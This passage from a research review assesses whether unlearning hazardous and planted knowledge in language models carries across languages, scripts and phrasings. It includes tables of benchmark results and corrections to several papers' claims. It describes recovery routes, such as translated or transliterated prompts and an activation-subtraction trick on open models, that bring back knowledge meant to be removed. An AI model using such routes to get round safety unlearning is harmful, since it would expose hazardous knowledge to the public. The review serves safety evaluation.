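| Zephyr 7B, SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 67% |

GPT-5.2 wrote the safe questions, and no human expert checked the biology ones, but the drops are too large for a few bad questions to explain. After RMU, Llama 3 did no better than guessing on safe biology. A low WMDP score in Korean could therefore mean that the model has lost the hazardous facts, most of its advanced biology or some of its Korean. To tell these apart, researchers would also need to test the model on harmless questions in Korean.

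### Translated questions after unlearning

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested whether models that had unlearned WMDP's subjects in English could still answer its questions in other languages. The models had been trained with either RMU or LLMU, which is a gradient-ascent method with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. They asked each model the questions in about 40 versions, including translations into 11 languages, and reported only the highest-scoring version. In the biology test, this version was a translation for three of the four models.

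| Model and method | Original model, English | Unlearned, English | Unlearned, best translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 66.3% | 14.6% | 29.3% (Hindi) |
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 66.3% | 18.5% | 25.4% (Bengali) |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% (Hindi) |

The fourth model, Llama 3 with RMU, got its highest score, 21.3%, on an English version, so it scored no higher than that in any of the 11 languages.

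Doshi and Stickland conclude that these methods don't really remove information, but only Llama 3 with LLMU scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. With 1,273 questions, guessing every answer would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of tests, and the best of 40 attempts would often be near the top of that range. Zephyr's 29.3% is only slightly above it. Llama 3's 37.4% is about ten standard errors above 25%, so it can't be due to luck.

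The English scores are also misleadingly low. A model that had forgotten everything but still picked an option each time would score about 25%, not 3%. These models scored lower because they often wrote something other than A, B, C or D, which counted as wrong. Doshi and Stickland even selected for this in the models they trained themselves, by searching for a version that scored below 20% in English. (For Zephyr with RMU on WMDP, they used the model that Li, Pan and colleagues had released.)

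Their figures for accuracy among answered questions make it possible to correct for this. Dividing the score by that accuracy gives the share of questions answered. A quarter of those answers would be right by luck, so

correct beyond guessing = score − 0.25 × share answered

For Zephyr with RMU in Hindi, the share answered is 29.3/32.1, or 91.3%, so the result is 29.3 − 0.25 × 91.3 ≈ 6.5 points.

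| Model, method and language | Questions answered | Correct among those answered | Correct beyond guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, RMU, English | 37% | 39.1% | 5.3 points |
| Zephyr, RMU, Hindi | 91% | 32.1% | 6.5 points |
| Zephyr, LLMU, English | 27% | 68.9% | 11.8 points |
| Zephyr, LLMU, Bengali | 76% | 33.3% | 6.3 points |
| Llama 3, LLMU, English | 5% | 59.4% | 1.7 points |
| Llama 3, LLMU, Hindi | 77% | 48.6% | 18.2 points |

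Zephyr with RMU showed almost no more knowledge in Hindi than in English. Its score was twice as high in Hindi mainly because it answered more often. Zephyr with LLMU scored higher in Bengali than in English but showed less knowledge. The real failure was Llama 3 with LLMU, which answered only one question in 20 in English but most of them in Hindi, where it got nearly half of its answers right. Unlearning had mostly stopped the model from answering in English, and that effect was much weaker in Hindi.

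The correction assumes that a model guesses whenever it answers without knowing, which may not be exactly true. It still works better than the raw scores, which can also understate what a model knows. On the cybersecurity questions, Llama 3 with LLMU scored 1.0% in English and 17.8% in Farsi, still below 25%. But of the questions it answered in Farsi, it got 46.8% right, about the same as the original model's accuracy in English.

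### Results when the model has to choose

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) checked what each model wrote. They also compared the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D and counted the most probable letter as its answer. The second method produces an answer to every question, so 25% is a fair baseline in every language.

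Jang and colleagues tested the same RMU version of Zephyr on the biology questions. When it had to choose an answer, it scored 30.7% in English and between 26.2% and 30.9% in 11 other languages, with an average of 28.8%. The 29.3% that Doshi and Stickland found in Hindi is therefore no higher than this English score. The doubling also didn't recur when Jang and colleagues scored the text the model wrote. It got only 15.9% and 17.6% on two Hindi versions of the test, because it answered only about half of the questions. How often the model answers in Hindi seems to depend on details of the translation or the prompt.

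They also tested other methods in three of those languages. The table includes ELM, which trains a model to avoid words that would show expertise in the hazardous subject.

| Model and method | English | Farsi | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 30.7% | 30.2% | 29.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 27.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 27.4% | 26.1% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
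| Zephyr 7B, ELM | 30.2% | 36.2% | 30.4% | 32.5% |

Translation had little effect on the results for RMU and gradient difference. This is the best evidence that removal of hazardous knowledge can carry over from English. The result for gradient difference also shows that methods based on gradient ascent don't always fail in the way LLMU did in Hindi, although Jang and colleagues didn't test this model in Hindi. The gradient difference model's general abilities had also suffered, which may explain some of its low scores. For ELM in Farsi, the same paper gives 36.2% in one table and 32.8% in another for what appears to be the same test, so the higher score is weak evidence of a leak.

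Scores of around 30% don't prove that hazardous knowledge survived, because the questions don't match the forget set exactly. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget set for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A model could lose everything in the forget set and still answer some questions using knowledge from other sources.

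Some questions also test harmless knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports 20 such questions in a sample of 128 on cybersecurity. A model that kept its original accuracy of 58% on those 20 and guessed on the rest would score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128, or about 30%, so 30% may be a more realistic target for cybersecurity than 25%. There is no similar estimate for biology, the subject of Jang and colleagues' translation tests.

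### How much did the models know before?

Both studies lack the control that matters most. They scored the original models in English but not in the other languages, so there is no way to calculate how much knowledge the models lost in each one. With scores before and after unlearning in the same language, and an answer to every question, the share of knowledge kept would be roughly

(score after − 25) / (score before − 25)

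RMU lowered Zephyr's English score from 66.5% to 30.7%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept 5.7 of its original 41.5 points above chance, or about 14%. In Telugu, it scored 27.0% after unlearning. If the original model had scored 55% in Telugu, unlearning would have removed over 90% of its knowledge there. But if it had scored only 28%, it would barely have known the answers before unlearning, and the low score would not show whether unlearning transferred.

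The problem is probably worst for Telugu and Bengali, which small models of that period often handled poorly. It is less serious for French and German, because a model that scored 66.5% in English would very likely have scored well above 30% in both before unlearning. Unlearning therefore probably transferred to them. Llama 3's 37.4% in Hindi is enough to show that some knowledge survived, even without a control, but measuring how much was lost would require one.

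Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, did include this control, though they studied knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They took a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the books and tested it with prompts translated into Spanish and Russian. GPT-4 rated how much knowledge of the books the continuations showed. The unlearned model scored lower than the original in both languages, which Lynch and colleagues take as a sign of meaningful transfer. But the original also scored much lower in Spanish and Russian than in English, so there was less knowledge to remove.

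The model may have learned to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary without forgetting the facts, and that habit could carry over to Spanish. The rating rises when a response uses names and terms from the books, and the unlearning method had trained the model to replace these with generic ones. On English trivia questions about the books, the unlearned model did about as well as the original.

### Two studies of small models

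Lynch and colleagues listed 17 earlier papers on unlearning in language models, none of which had tested another language. Two years later, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still called the subject "largely unexplored". The published evidence on hazardous knowledge seems to consist mainly of the translation tests by Doshi and Stickland and by Jang and colleagues. Both used machine translation, and a model that fails a badly translated question can appear to have forgotten the answer. Both also tested models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Those models scored about 66% to 71% on WMDP biology before unlearning, while the newer open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86%. Models that know more biology and read Hindi better have more knowledge to unlearn in Hindi.

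Neither study tested open-ended answers in other languages, although an attacker would want an explanation rather than the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Feng and colleagues found that conclusions about unlearning can change with the test format. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) recommends using open questions as well as multiple choice, partly because multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that methods such as NPO do to a model's other abilities.

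Researchers could run the missing control without any training by scoring the original versions of Zephyr and Llama 3 on the translated questions. Both models are public, and so are Jang and colleagues' prompts. Adding translated MMLU questions would show whether unlearning had also damaged the models' German or Korean.

Most multilingual research on unlearning uses invented facts rather than hazardous knowledge. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses facts about fictional authors. Researchers choose which languages a model learns these facts in and can train a second model without them for comparison.

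## How far does forgetting spread when the facts are planted?

Forgetting spreads unevenly, and how far it spreads seems to depend on whether the model learned the facts in one language or several. When researchers plant invented facts, they can check what a model knew in each language before unlearning, which the biology tests didn't do. They can also compare the result with a model that never saw those facts.

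The usual source of invented facts is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, on matters such as birthplace and prizes. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, then try to make it forget the answers about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried made a model behave as if it had never been trained on those answers, even in English. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) followed the same procedure and found that models lost much of their general usefulness under gradient difference.

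Planted facts are a less realistic test than hazardous knowledge. A model learns them during brief fine-tuning, and Xiang and colleagues warn that unlearning may affect knowledge from pre-training differently.

In an early multilingual study, *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) found that existing unlearning methods did not transfer across languages, and proposed a new one for removing information across languages. Later experiments found a good deal of transfer under some conditions and almost none under others.

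### How much of a fact is gone?

A comparison model makes it possible to put every language on the same scale. Skow and colleagues calculate

removal = (p_before − p_after) / (p_before − p_never)

- p_before is the probability that the model gives to the right answer after learning the facts, adjusted for the answer's length.
- p_after is the same probability after unlearning.
- p_never is the probability from the comparison model.

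Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 before unlearning. The comparison model gives it 0.10, because some of the wording is predictable without the fact. If unlearning lowers the first model's probability to 0.20, removal is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 80%, and 20% of the planted knowledge is still accessible.

If unlearning lowers the probability of the true answer to 0.05, removal is 110%. This is over-suppression, meaning that the model now assigns the true answer a lower probability than a model never trained on the fact would. Training has either taught the model to avoid the answer or damaged its ability to write in that language, and neither is the same as never having learned the fact. Scores above 100% can also hide leaks in other languages, since 150% in one language and 50% in another average to 100%.

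### Facts learned in one language

English unlearning works well in several languages if the model learned the material in English. Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, took 100 news stories and added a false claim to each, such as that artworks in a museum exhibition contained subliminal messages. They trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B on the true stories in English and the false ones in a different language for each copy. A tenth copy, trained only on the true stories, almost never produced the false claims.

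Lu and Koehn then ran gradient difference on new English versions of the stories. In the copy trained on the false stories in English, this removed 94% of the false answers, regardless of the language of the question. In the other eight copies, the result depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

| Language of the question | Change in false answers after English unlearning |
|---|---|
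| English | −90% |
| Other high-resource languages | −63% |
| The language of the false stories | −55%, with no further progress |
| Other low-resource languages | A smaller fall, and sometimes a rise |

A developer who tested only in English would have thought the false claims were nearly gone. The low-resource languages were Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian, and false answers rose most clearly in Armenian.

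Unlearning in the language of the false stories had nearly the opposite effect. It removed 97% of false answers in that language and 84% in low-resource ones, but increased false answers to English questions by 11%. Lu and Koehn suggest that models answer questions in high-resource languages using knowledge that has spread between languages, but answer those in low-resource languages from a memory tied to the original text. They point out that, before unlearning, answers to questions in low-resource languages often included text in the language of the false stories.

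Splitting the unlearning data evenly between English and the language of the false stories removed nearly all false answers in every language. It also did less harm to accuracy on English test questions, which stayed at 92%, compared with 85% after English-only unlearning. Lu and Koehn report that a mix of several languages also works if it includes English and the original language, so a developer doesn't have to know exactly which language the false material came from. They could also identify the original language, because the false text was unusually predictable to the model in that language. When they unlearned in 20 languages that included neither English nor the original language, false answers in low-resource languages more than doubled.

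Xiang and colleagues varied the languages more systematically. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about TOFU's fictional authors in one of five languages, then used DPO in English to make it prefer "I don't know" to the right answer. The table gives the model's score out of 100 in the language in which it had learned the facts. The scores come from a program that checks whether two answers mean the same thing.

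| Language of learning | Before unlearning | After English unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 3 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 |
| German | 90 | 49 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 |

Unlearning in English removed about half of what the model had learned in Turkish and German, little of what it had learned in Russian and, on average, none of what it had learned in Chinese.

The Turkish result is odd because the model could barely answer the questions in English, where it scored 11 before unlearning. Xiang and colleagues think that the model still retrieves the facts when asked in English, but can't turn them into an English answer. A test on facts learned in English supports this. When they asked in German, the model scored only 11, but telling it to reply in English raised the score by 61 points. A model can therefore score low in a second language even when it has stored many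 of the facts.

It also makes transfer from English to other languages, the direction that matters most here, hard to measure. When the facts were learned in English, tests in the other four languages showed little knowledge of them even before unlearning. Scores in those languages started at 10 to 15 and fell to between 4 and 10 after English unlearning.

### A test in 174 languages and scripts

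Skow and colleagues ran the broadest version of this experiment. They fine-tuned three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B) on invented facts in each of 27 languages, then trained the models to unlearn them in the same language. They tested the results in 174 combinations of language and script. They compared methods at the first point in training where removal in the source language reached 95%, since otherwise a method could seem to transfer well just by training for longer.

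| Method | Removal in the source language | Removal with only the question translated | Removal with question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Knowledge left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% | 26.2% |

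Gradient difference's average removal of 110.5% is misleading because over-suppression in some languages offset incomplete removal in others. In the language where it worked worst, an average of 26.2% of the knowledge was still accessible, and 29% of the other languages fell short of 90% removal.

RMU left the most knowledge behind, although it had done well on translated questions about hazardous biology. Those questions were multiple choice and tested knowledge from pre-training, while Skow and colleagues planted the facts and measured the probability of a full written answer. Either difference could have caused the weaker result, so RMU's success on biology doesn't show that it would stop a model from explaining the same facts in another language.

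These averages cover all 27 source languages, so they don't show how well unlearning in English works. Skow and colleagues tested that in another experiment, using models that had learned the facts in six languages.

### Facts learned in several languages

For the six-language experiment, Skow and colleagues made nine models, one for each combination of three model families and three sets of languages. They applied SimNPO in only some of the six languages and measured how much knowledge was left in the rest. When they used only one language, English was the best choice in eight of the nine models. But unlearning in English still left 64% to 77% of the planted knowledge accessible in the other five languages, so it removed only 23% to 36%. The same method removed an average of 82% when the models had learned the facts in one language.

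The comparison isn't exact, because the 82% covers other source languages and many more evaluation languages. But the gap is large, and a plausible reason is how much the model had learned in each language. Training in one language raised the probability of the right answer by 0.82 in that language, but by an average of only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another. A model trained on the answers in six languages learns them well in all six, so English unlearning has much more to remove in each.

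After unlearning in English, 55% of the models' free-form answers still revealed the whole fact. That average includes English, so if none of the English answers did, the rate in the other five languages was about 66%. Unlearning in all six languages lowered the average to 14%, but the share of gibberish answers rose from 3% to 17%.

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, also planted the facts in every language they tested, teaching Aya Expanse 8B about TOFU's fictional authors in ten languages. They then removed two of these authors using data in one language at a time. The three removal methods were gradient difference, gradient difference with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions, and NPO.

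The results below come from applying the removal formula to their figures for English unlearning. Adjusting for the comparison model matters most in Hindi, where that model gave the right answer a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.09 in English.

| Evaluation language | Gradient difference | Gradient difference with penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 110% | 110% | 82% |
| French | 84% | 97% | 33% |
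| Indonesian | 77% | 89% | 23% |
| Korean | 76% | 86% | 30% |
| Russian | 55% | 67% | 17% |
| Japanese | 44% | 53% | 13% |
| Hebrew | 38% | 49% | 14% |
| Arabic | 35% | 46% | 10% |
| Farsi | 32% | 40% | 6% |
| Hindi | 18% | 28% | 3% |

Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting mostly stays in the language of the unlearning data. That fits the results for NPO well, since it removed an average of 16% in the nine other languages. The conclusion is too strong for gradient difference, which removed an average of 51% without the penalty and 61% with it. With the penalty, it removed nearly everything in French.

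They also say that transfer is largely the same across methods. This is true of the ranking of languages, since French was always near the top and Hindi always last, but the amounts differ greatly. NPO may have transferred less partly because it also removed less in English. Stopping all three methods at the same level of English removal, as Skow and colleagues did, would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

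The failure shows in the model's answers about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the fictional authors, who had won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the model invented a Persian prize when asked about his awards in English, but named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

### Why did stereotypes fade more widely?

English unlearning worked in every language when Farashah and colleagues used it on stereotypes instead of facts. They turned a collection of national stereotypes into multiple-choice questions, such as where a wealthy person comes from, with several nationalities and "Unknown" as the options. After English unlearning, the same model chose the stereotyped answer much less often in all ten languages, and NPO gave similar results.

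The training differed, though. For the facts about authors, it only made the right answers less likely. For the stereotypes, it also rewarded the answer "Unknown", so the model learned a new response. This is closer to refusal training, which often transfers well, than to removing a fact. A model could learn to choose "Unknown" in Hindi while keeping every association behind the stereotype.

The model could also choose "Unknown" too often. Farashah and colleagues found that, without a penalty for changing its answers to general questions, the model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions. They included that penalty in their experiments, but a better check for overuse of "Unknown" would be to test the model in each language on multiple-choice questions that have a correct answer. The original model was also more biased in some languages than in others, which makes it hard to compare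 improvement across languages.

### What predicts where forgetting spreads?

Farashah and colleagues tested how well three kinds of linguistic distance predicted the amount of transfer between each pair of languages. Syntactic distance, or how much two languages differ in grammar, was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40. Differences in which sounds the languages use came next (0.22 to 0.30), followed by other differences in pronunciation (0.12 to 0.17).

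Even the best of these is weak, since a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the model lost about three-quarters of the planted knowledge in Korean but less than a fifth in Hindi, even though Hindi is related to English and Korean isn't. The statistical tests also make the correlations look more certain than they are, because they treat the 90 ordered pairs of languages as independent when each language appears in 18 of the pairs.

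Xiang and colleagues instead emphasise script and language family as predictors. In their results, Turkish lost far more than Russian after English unlearning, which suggests that a shared alphabet can matter more than a shared language family. The amount of training text seemed important in Lu and Koehn's work, but it can't explain why Indonesian did so much better than Hindi in Aya Expanse, since Farashah and colleagues put both in the same resource class.

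Skow and colleagues found that the languages that gain most when a model learns a fact also tend to lose most when it unlearns it. When both question and answer were translated, the typical rank correlation was between 0.60 and 0.90 for SimNPO and gradient difference, and between 0.35 and 0.74 for RMU. Part of this correlation is automatic, because gain and loss both depend on the probability of the right answer just before unlearning. A language where that probability is high will usually score high on both. The correlation also does not measure whether forgetting was complete.

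The distance between two languages is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain why forgetting transfers better in one direction than the other. With the penalised version of gradient difference, unlearning in English removed 67% of the planted knowledge in Russian, while unlearning in Russian removed 89% in English. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* suggests that when two languages share only some of the parameters that store a fact, removal can succeed in the source language and leave traces in the other. That explains why traces remain, but not which direction will work better. Xiang and colleagues found that languages with a lot of training text, such as English, tend to be the stronger sources, but in this comparison Russian was the stronger source.

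### Choosing languages for unlearning

A developer with the budget for unlearning data in three languages may not get the best set by choosing the three that work best individually. Languages add little to one another when forgetting spreads from them to the same neighbouring languages. In Skow and colleagues' experiment, English was usually the best single choice. But in one run with languages in varied scripts, the best set for both Aya and Qwen was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, and the worst was English, Spanish and Chinese.

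Skow and colleagues therefore built a method called COVER, which chooses a set using only harmless text.

1. Run the same harmless examples through the model in every language and record its internal states.
2. For each pair of languages, measure how much closer an example is to its translation than to the most similar unrelated example. This difference is the pair's margin.
3. For each possible set of three source languages, give every remaining language the margin of its best-matched source.
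4. Average these margins and prefer sets with a high average.

For example, if Hindi has a margin of 0.08 with Arabic and 0.05 with English, a set containing Arabic and English gets 0.08 for Hindi. The full method also uses features such as the weakest margin, and weights each one based on earlier unlearning runs. Step 2 resembles the retrieval test that predicted detoxification in mGPT, since both check whether a translation is closer than the alternatives.

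On new sets of invented facts, COVER left 8% to 27% less knowledge in the remaining languages than the average set of three languages did. In one test on Aya, it left about 29% of the knowledge, compared with 39% for the average set. The gains were smaller on real news articles with human translations, at 6% for Aya and 3% for Qwen when prompts began at the start of an article. In a single run of the six-language experiment, one set of three left only 8% of the knowledge in the remaining languages, but averaged over five runs, the best set for each model left between 20% and 46%.

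### Does the model forget the fact or the question?

Forgetting can fail to spread even within one language. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, so Skow and colleagues compared questions in that form with the same questions in Devanagari, Hindi's own script, keeping the answers in Devanagari. In one example, the researchers made a model unlearn a fact about an author's genre using the Latin-letter question. The probability of the right answer to that question dropped from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but for the same question in Devanagari it only dropped from 0.984 to 0.955.

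Across 16 training runs, unlearning worked much better when the test question was in the same script as the training questions. With SimNPO, the gap was 6.05 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about 400 in probability, and it was larger with RMU. The language and meaning were the same in both scripts, so unlearning must have depended heavily on the form of the question.

Rewording an English question can also change the probability of the right answer after unlearning. In one case, it was 0.827 when the question began with "Tell me" and 0.621 with another wording. A test with one fixed phrasing could therefore miss knowledge that remains, even in the source language.

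To look for the same problem, Xiang and colleagues compared the model's internal states before and after unlearning. They found little change in the early and middle layers, where the model represents different languages most similarly. Most of the change was in the late layers, which prepare the answer. If unlearning mainly blocks the model from giving the answer, removing the block should bring the facts back.

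To test this, they took the model that still knew everything and had it unlearn a different group of authors. They recorded how this shifted the model's internal states on English questions. They then subtracted that shift from the first unlearned model's states while it answered questions about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten. The shift contained no information about those authors, yet subtracting it recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The subtraction also brought back facts in the other four languages, most of all in Chinese. Random changes of the same size recovered much less.

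These recovery rates are upper limits, since the researchers tuned the strength of the change on the test questions. Their main method trained the model to say "I don't know", so it unsurprisingly learned to withhold facts, but gradient ascent and NPO showed the same pattern. An attacker would need access to the model's internal states, which anyone who downloads an open model has.

### Should forgetting ever stay in one language?

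A request to remove hazardous knowledge covers every language. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, also consider requests to remove something in one language and keep it in the others. They taught Llama 3.1 8B about events after its release, in ten languages, and then made it unlearn some of the facts in one language at a time. Each fact to forget was paired with a closely related fact to keep. For example, the model had to forget Hurricane Helene but remember Hurricane Milton, another major storm of the same season.

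The table shows the results when the goal was to forget a fact everywhere. Each score is an average over all ten source languages and measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the model's wording matches the right answer.

| Model | Facts to forget, source language | Facts to forget, other languages | Facts to keep, source language | Facts to keep, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
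| Never taught the facts to forget | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Shao and colleagues call the forgetting incomplete because scores were higher in the other languages than in the source language. But every method caused too much forgetting on average, even in the other languages, compared with the model that never learned the facts. The clearer failure, shown in the last column, is that NPO lost about half of the neighbouring facts in the other languages, though it preserved them in the source language, where its training data protected them.

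This helps explain why forgetting spread much further here than in the six-language experiment by Skow and colleagues, who stopped training soon after their model forgot the facts in the source language. NPO also cut the model's accuracy on a multilingual reading test from 81% to 57%, so some of the apparent transfer is probably general damage to the model.

The averages also hide cases where facts unlearned in one language remain accessible in another. With gradient difference, the model still scored 0.52 on English questions about the facts it should have forgotten after unlearning in Bengali, but only 0.01 on Bengali questions after unlearning in English. With gradient ascent, unlearning in English brought scores close to zero in every language, but it also destroyed the facts the model was meant to keep.

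None of the six methods that Shao and colleagues tested could confine forgetting to one language. SimNPO, for example, lowered the score in the source language from 0.82 to 0.10, as intended, but also lowered it in the other languages from 0.81 to 0.15. The same methods can also leave knowledge behind when the goal is to remove it from every language.

It is hard to think of a fact that a model should know in French but not in German. Shao and colleagues present forgetting a fact in only one language as a stress test of control, not as a typical deletion request. A developer who wanted different behaviour in one language could filter the model's answers in that language without changing its weights. There is a stronger case for making a model forget a word in only one language. A model that avoids "negro" in English still needs it in Spanish, where it is the ordinary word for black.

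## When does forgetting fail to cross languages, or only appear to?

Unlearning may fail to carry over to a second language because training changed the wrong layers of the model. It can also seem to work in every language when it hasn't, because the model may still give the fact it was trained to forget in a language that the scoring method doesn't recognise.

### Which layers should unlearning change?

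Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changed a model's late layers, and that reversing the change brought many facts back. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, argue that whether forgetting spreads to other languages depends on which layers are targeted. They start from a common account of multilingual models, in which early layers deal with surface form, such as script and spelling, middle layers represent meaning in much the same way for every language, and late layers turn that meaning into words of the output language.

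If this account is right, changing a middle layer should remove a fact in every language. Changing a late layer should come too late to do this, because the model has already retrieved the fact by then. Changing an early layer should damage the model's ability to read some languages. The account might also explain why a model that had unlearned facts in Hindi typed in Latin letters could still recall them in Devanagari, if unlearning had acted on layers where the model still represents the two scripts differently.

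To test it, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in seven languages on 203 high-school chemistry questions, which stood in for hazardous knowledge, and 2,000 history and law questions. They then used RMU, which pushes the model's internal state on unwanted text towards a random point, and let it change only one of the model's 32 layers at a time. The forget and retain sets were in English, Spanish and Portuguese. After fine-tuning, German, French, Hindi and Italian were used only for testing. The table gives accuracy in three of the languages.

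| Layer changed | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, German | History and law, English | History and law, German | History and law, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 68% | 84% | 58% | 23% |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 63% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 | 2% | 0% | 75% | 35% | 6% |
| 9 | 2% | 1% | 77% | 49% | 20% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 79% | 56% | 24% |
| 30 | 86% | 69% | 84% | 58% | 23% |

Layers 9 and 16 gave the result the account predicts. Knowledge of chemistry disappeared in all seven languages, while most knowledge of history and law remained, even in languages that the retain set didn't cover.

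The failure at layer 2 is harder to interpret. Italian fell from 62% to 0%, while French kept 10%. We would expect the languages most like those the retain set directly protected (English, Spanish and Portuguese) to suffer least, and Italian is a close relative of Spanish and Portuguese. The damage also depends on the method, so early layers aren't always a bad place to intervene. With SimNPO, changing layer 2 removed nearly all of the chemistry but lowered the average for history and law only from 59% to 55%. German fell only from 58% to 51%.

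Unlearning at layer 30 failed in English too, so the failure there is little evidence about whether forgetting crosses languages. The training seems to have changed almost nothing. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu chose their settings at the middle layer and reused them at other layers, though they report that other settings also failed at layer 30.

A bigger problem is that none of these single-layer experiments reproduced the failure the account is meant to explain. If late layers were the reason forgetting stays in one language, changing them should remove chemistry knowledge in English and leave it in German. Instead, the experiments removed it from every language or from none.

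### How MUTE picks a layer

The MUTE method (Multilingual Unlearning via Targeted Erasure) selects a layer before unlearning begins, using two measurements of the model's internal states on translated questions.

- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how a layer arranges the same questions in two languages. Suppose that, in English, questions about acids lie close together and far from questions about gases. CKA is high if the Hindi versions have the same arrangement.
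- The linguistic regions development score (LRDS) measures how far a layer groups text by language. It is the average similarity of unrelated questions in the same language, minus the average similarity of unrelated questions in different languages. If those averages were 0.62 and 0.60, the score would be 0.02.

A layer qualifies if its average CKA is higher than the mean for all layers and its LRDS is no more than α times the lowest value in the model. In Llama 3.1, the lowest LRDS was 0.0039 and α was 2.5, so the limit was about 0.01. Layers 8 to 23 qualified. For RMU, MUTE uses the earliest qualifying layer where CKA is close to its peak, which was layer 9, on the theory that an early disruption carries through all the later layers.

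Layer 16, however, did better, leaving no correct chemistry answers in any language and keeping history and law at an average of 57%, compared with 55% for layer 9. Choosing α is also partly a matter of judgement. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu recommend setting it by looking at each model's curves, and their values range from 1.5 to 4.4.

The results for Qwen2.5 7B are a stronger reason to doubt the selection rule. These are averages over 12 languages.

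| Layer changed | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| 12 | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| 15 | 28.2% | 13.3% |
| 19 (MUTE's choice) | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 23 | 33.7% | 14.0% |

MUTE's qualifying range for this model was layers 19 to 24. Changing layer 12, which is outside that range, removed far more chemistry knowledge than changing layer 19 did, while lowering history and law scores by less than two points. Unlearning mostly failed at layer 23, which is inside the range but which the researchers count as a deep layer. Depth clearly matters, but these two measurements didn't identify the best depth.

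BLOOM adds little evidence. It averaged only 14% on chemistry and 8% on history and law even after fine-tuning, so it had little knowledge to unlearn or retain.

### Did MUTE remove the chemistry?

A drop to 1% may not mean complete removal, because guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 scored only 12% in English and 3% to 7% in the other languages, probably because it often failed to answer in the expected form. After unlearning, it scored even lower.

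To check for removal, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu used a technique called the logit lens. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last one, and converts the residual stream there into probabilities for the next token:

P(y | x, layer l) = softmax(E · norm(h_l))_y

Here h_l is the residual stream at layer l, norm rescales it, E contains the output vectors of all the tokens, and y is the correct answer. If unlearning only blocked the answer in the final layers, it should still be detectable with the lens in the middle layers.

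When RMU changed layer 9, the lens probability of the right answer fell from 29.4% to 1.5% in English and from 25.4% to 1.2% in Hindi. The researchers take this as confirmation that the knowledge is gone. But before fine-tuning, the model gave the right answer a lens probability of 23.0% in English, about what guessing among four options would produce. Successful removal should have returned the probability to roughly that level. A figure of 1.5% suggests that the model no longer represents any of the four options when it reads a chemistry question.

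This is useful evidence against a block in the last few layers, but it doesn't show that the facts were removed. They could still be in the weights, with the model unable to retrieve them because its internal state is scrambled. A better test would try to recover them, for example by retraining the model on half of the chemistry questions and testing it on the other half.

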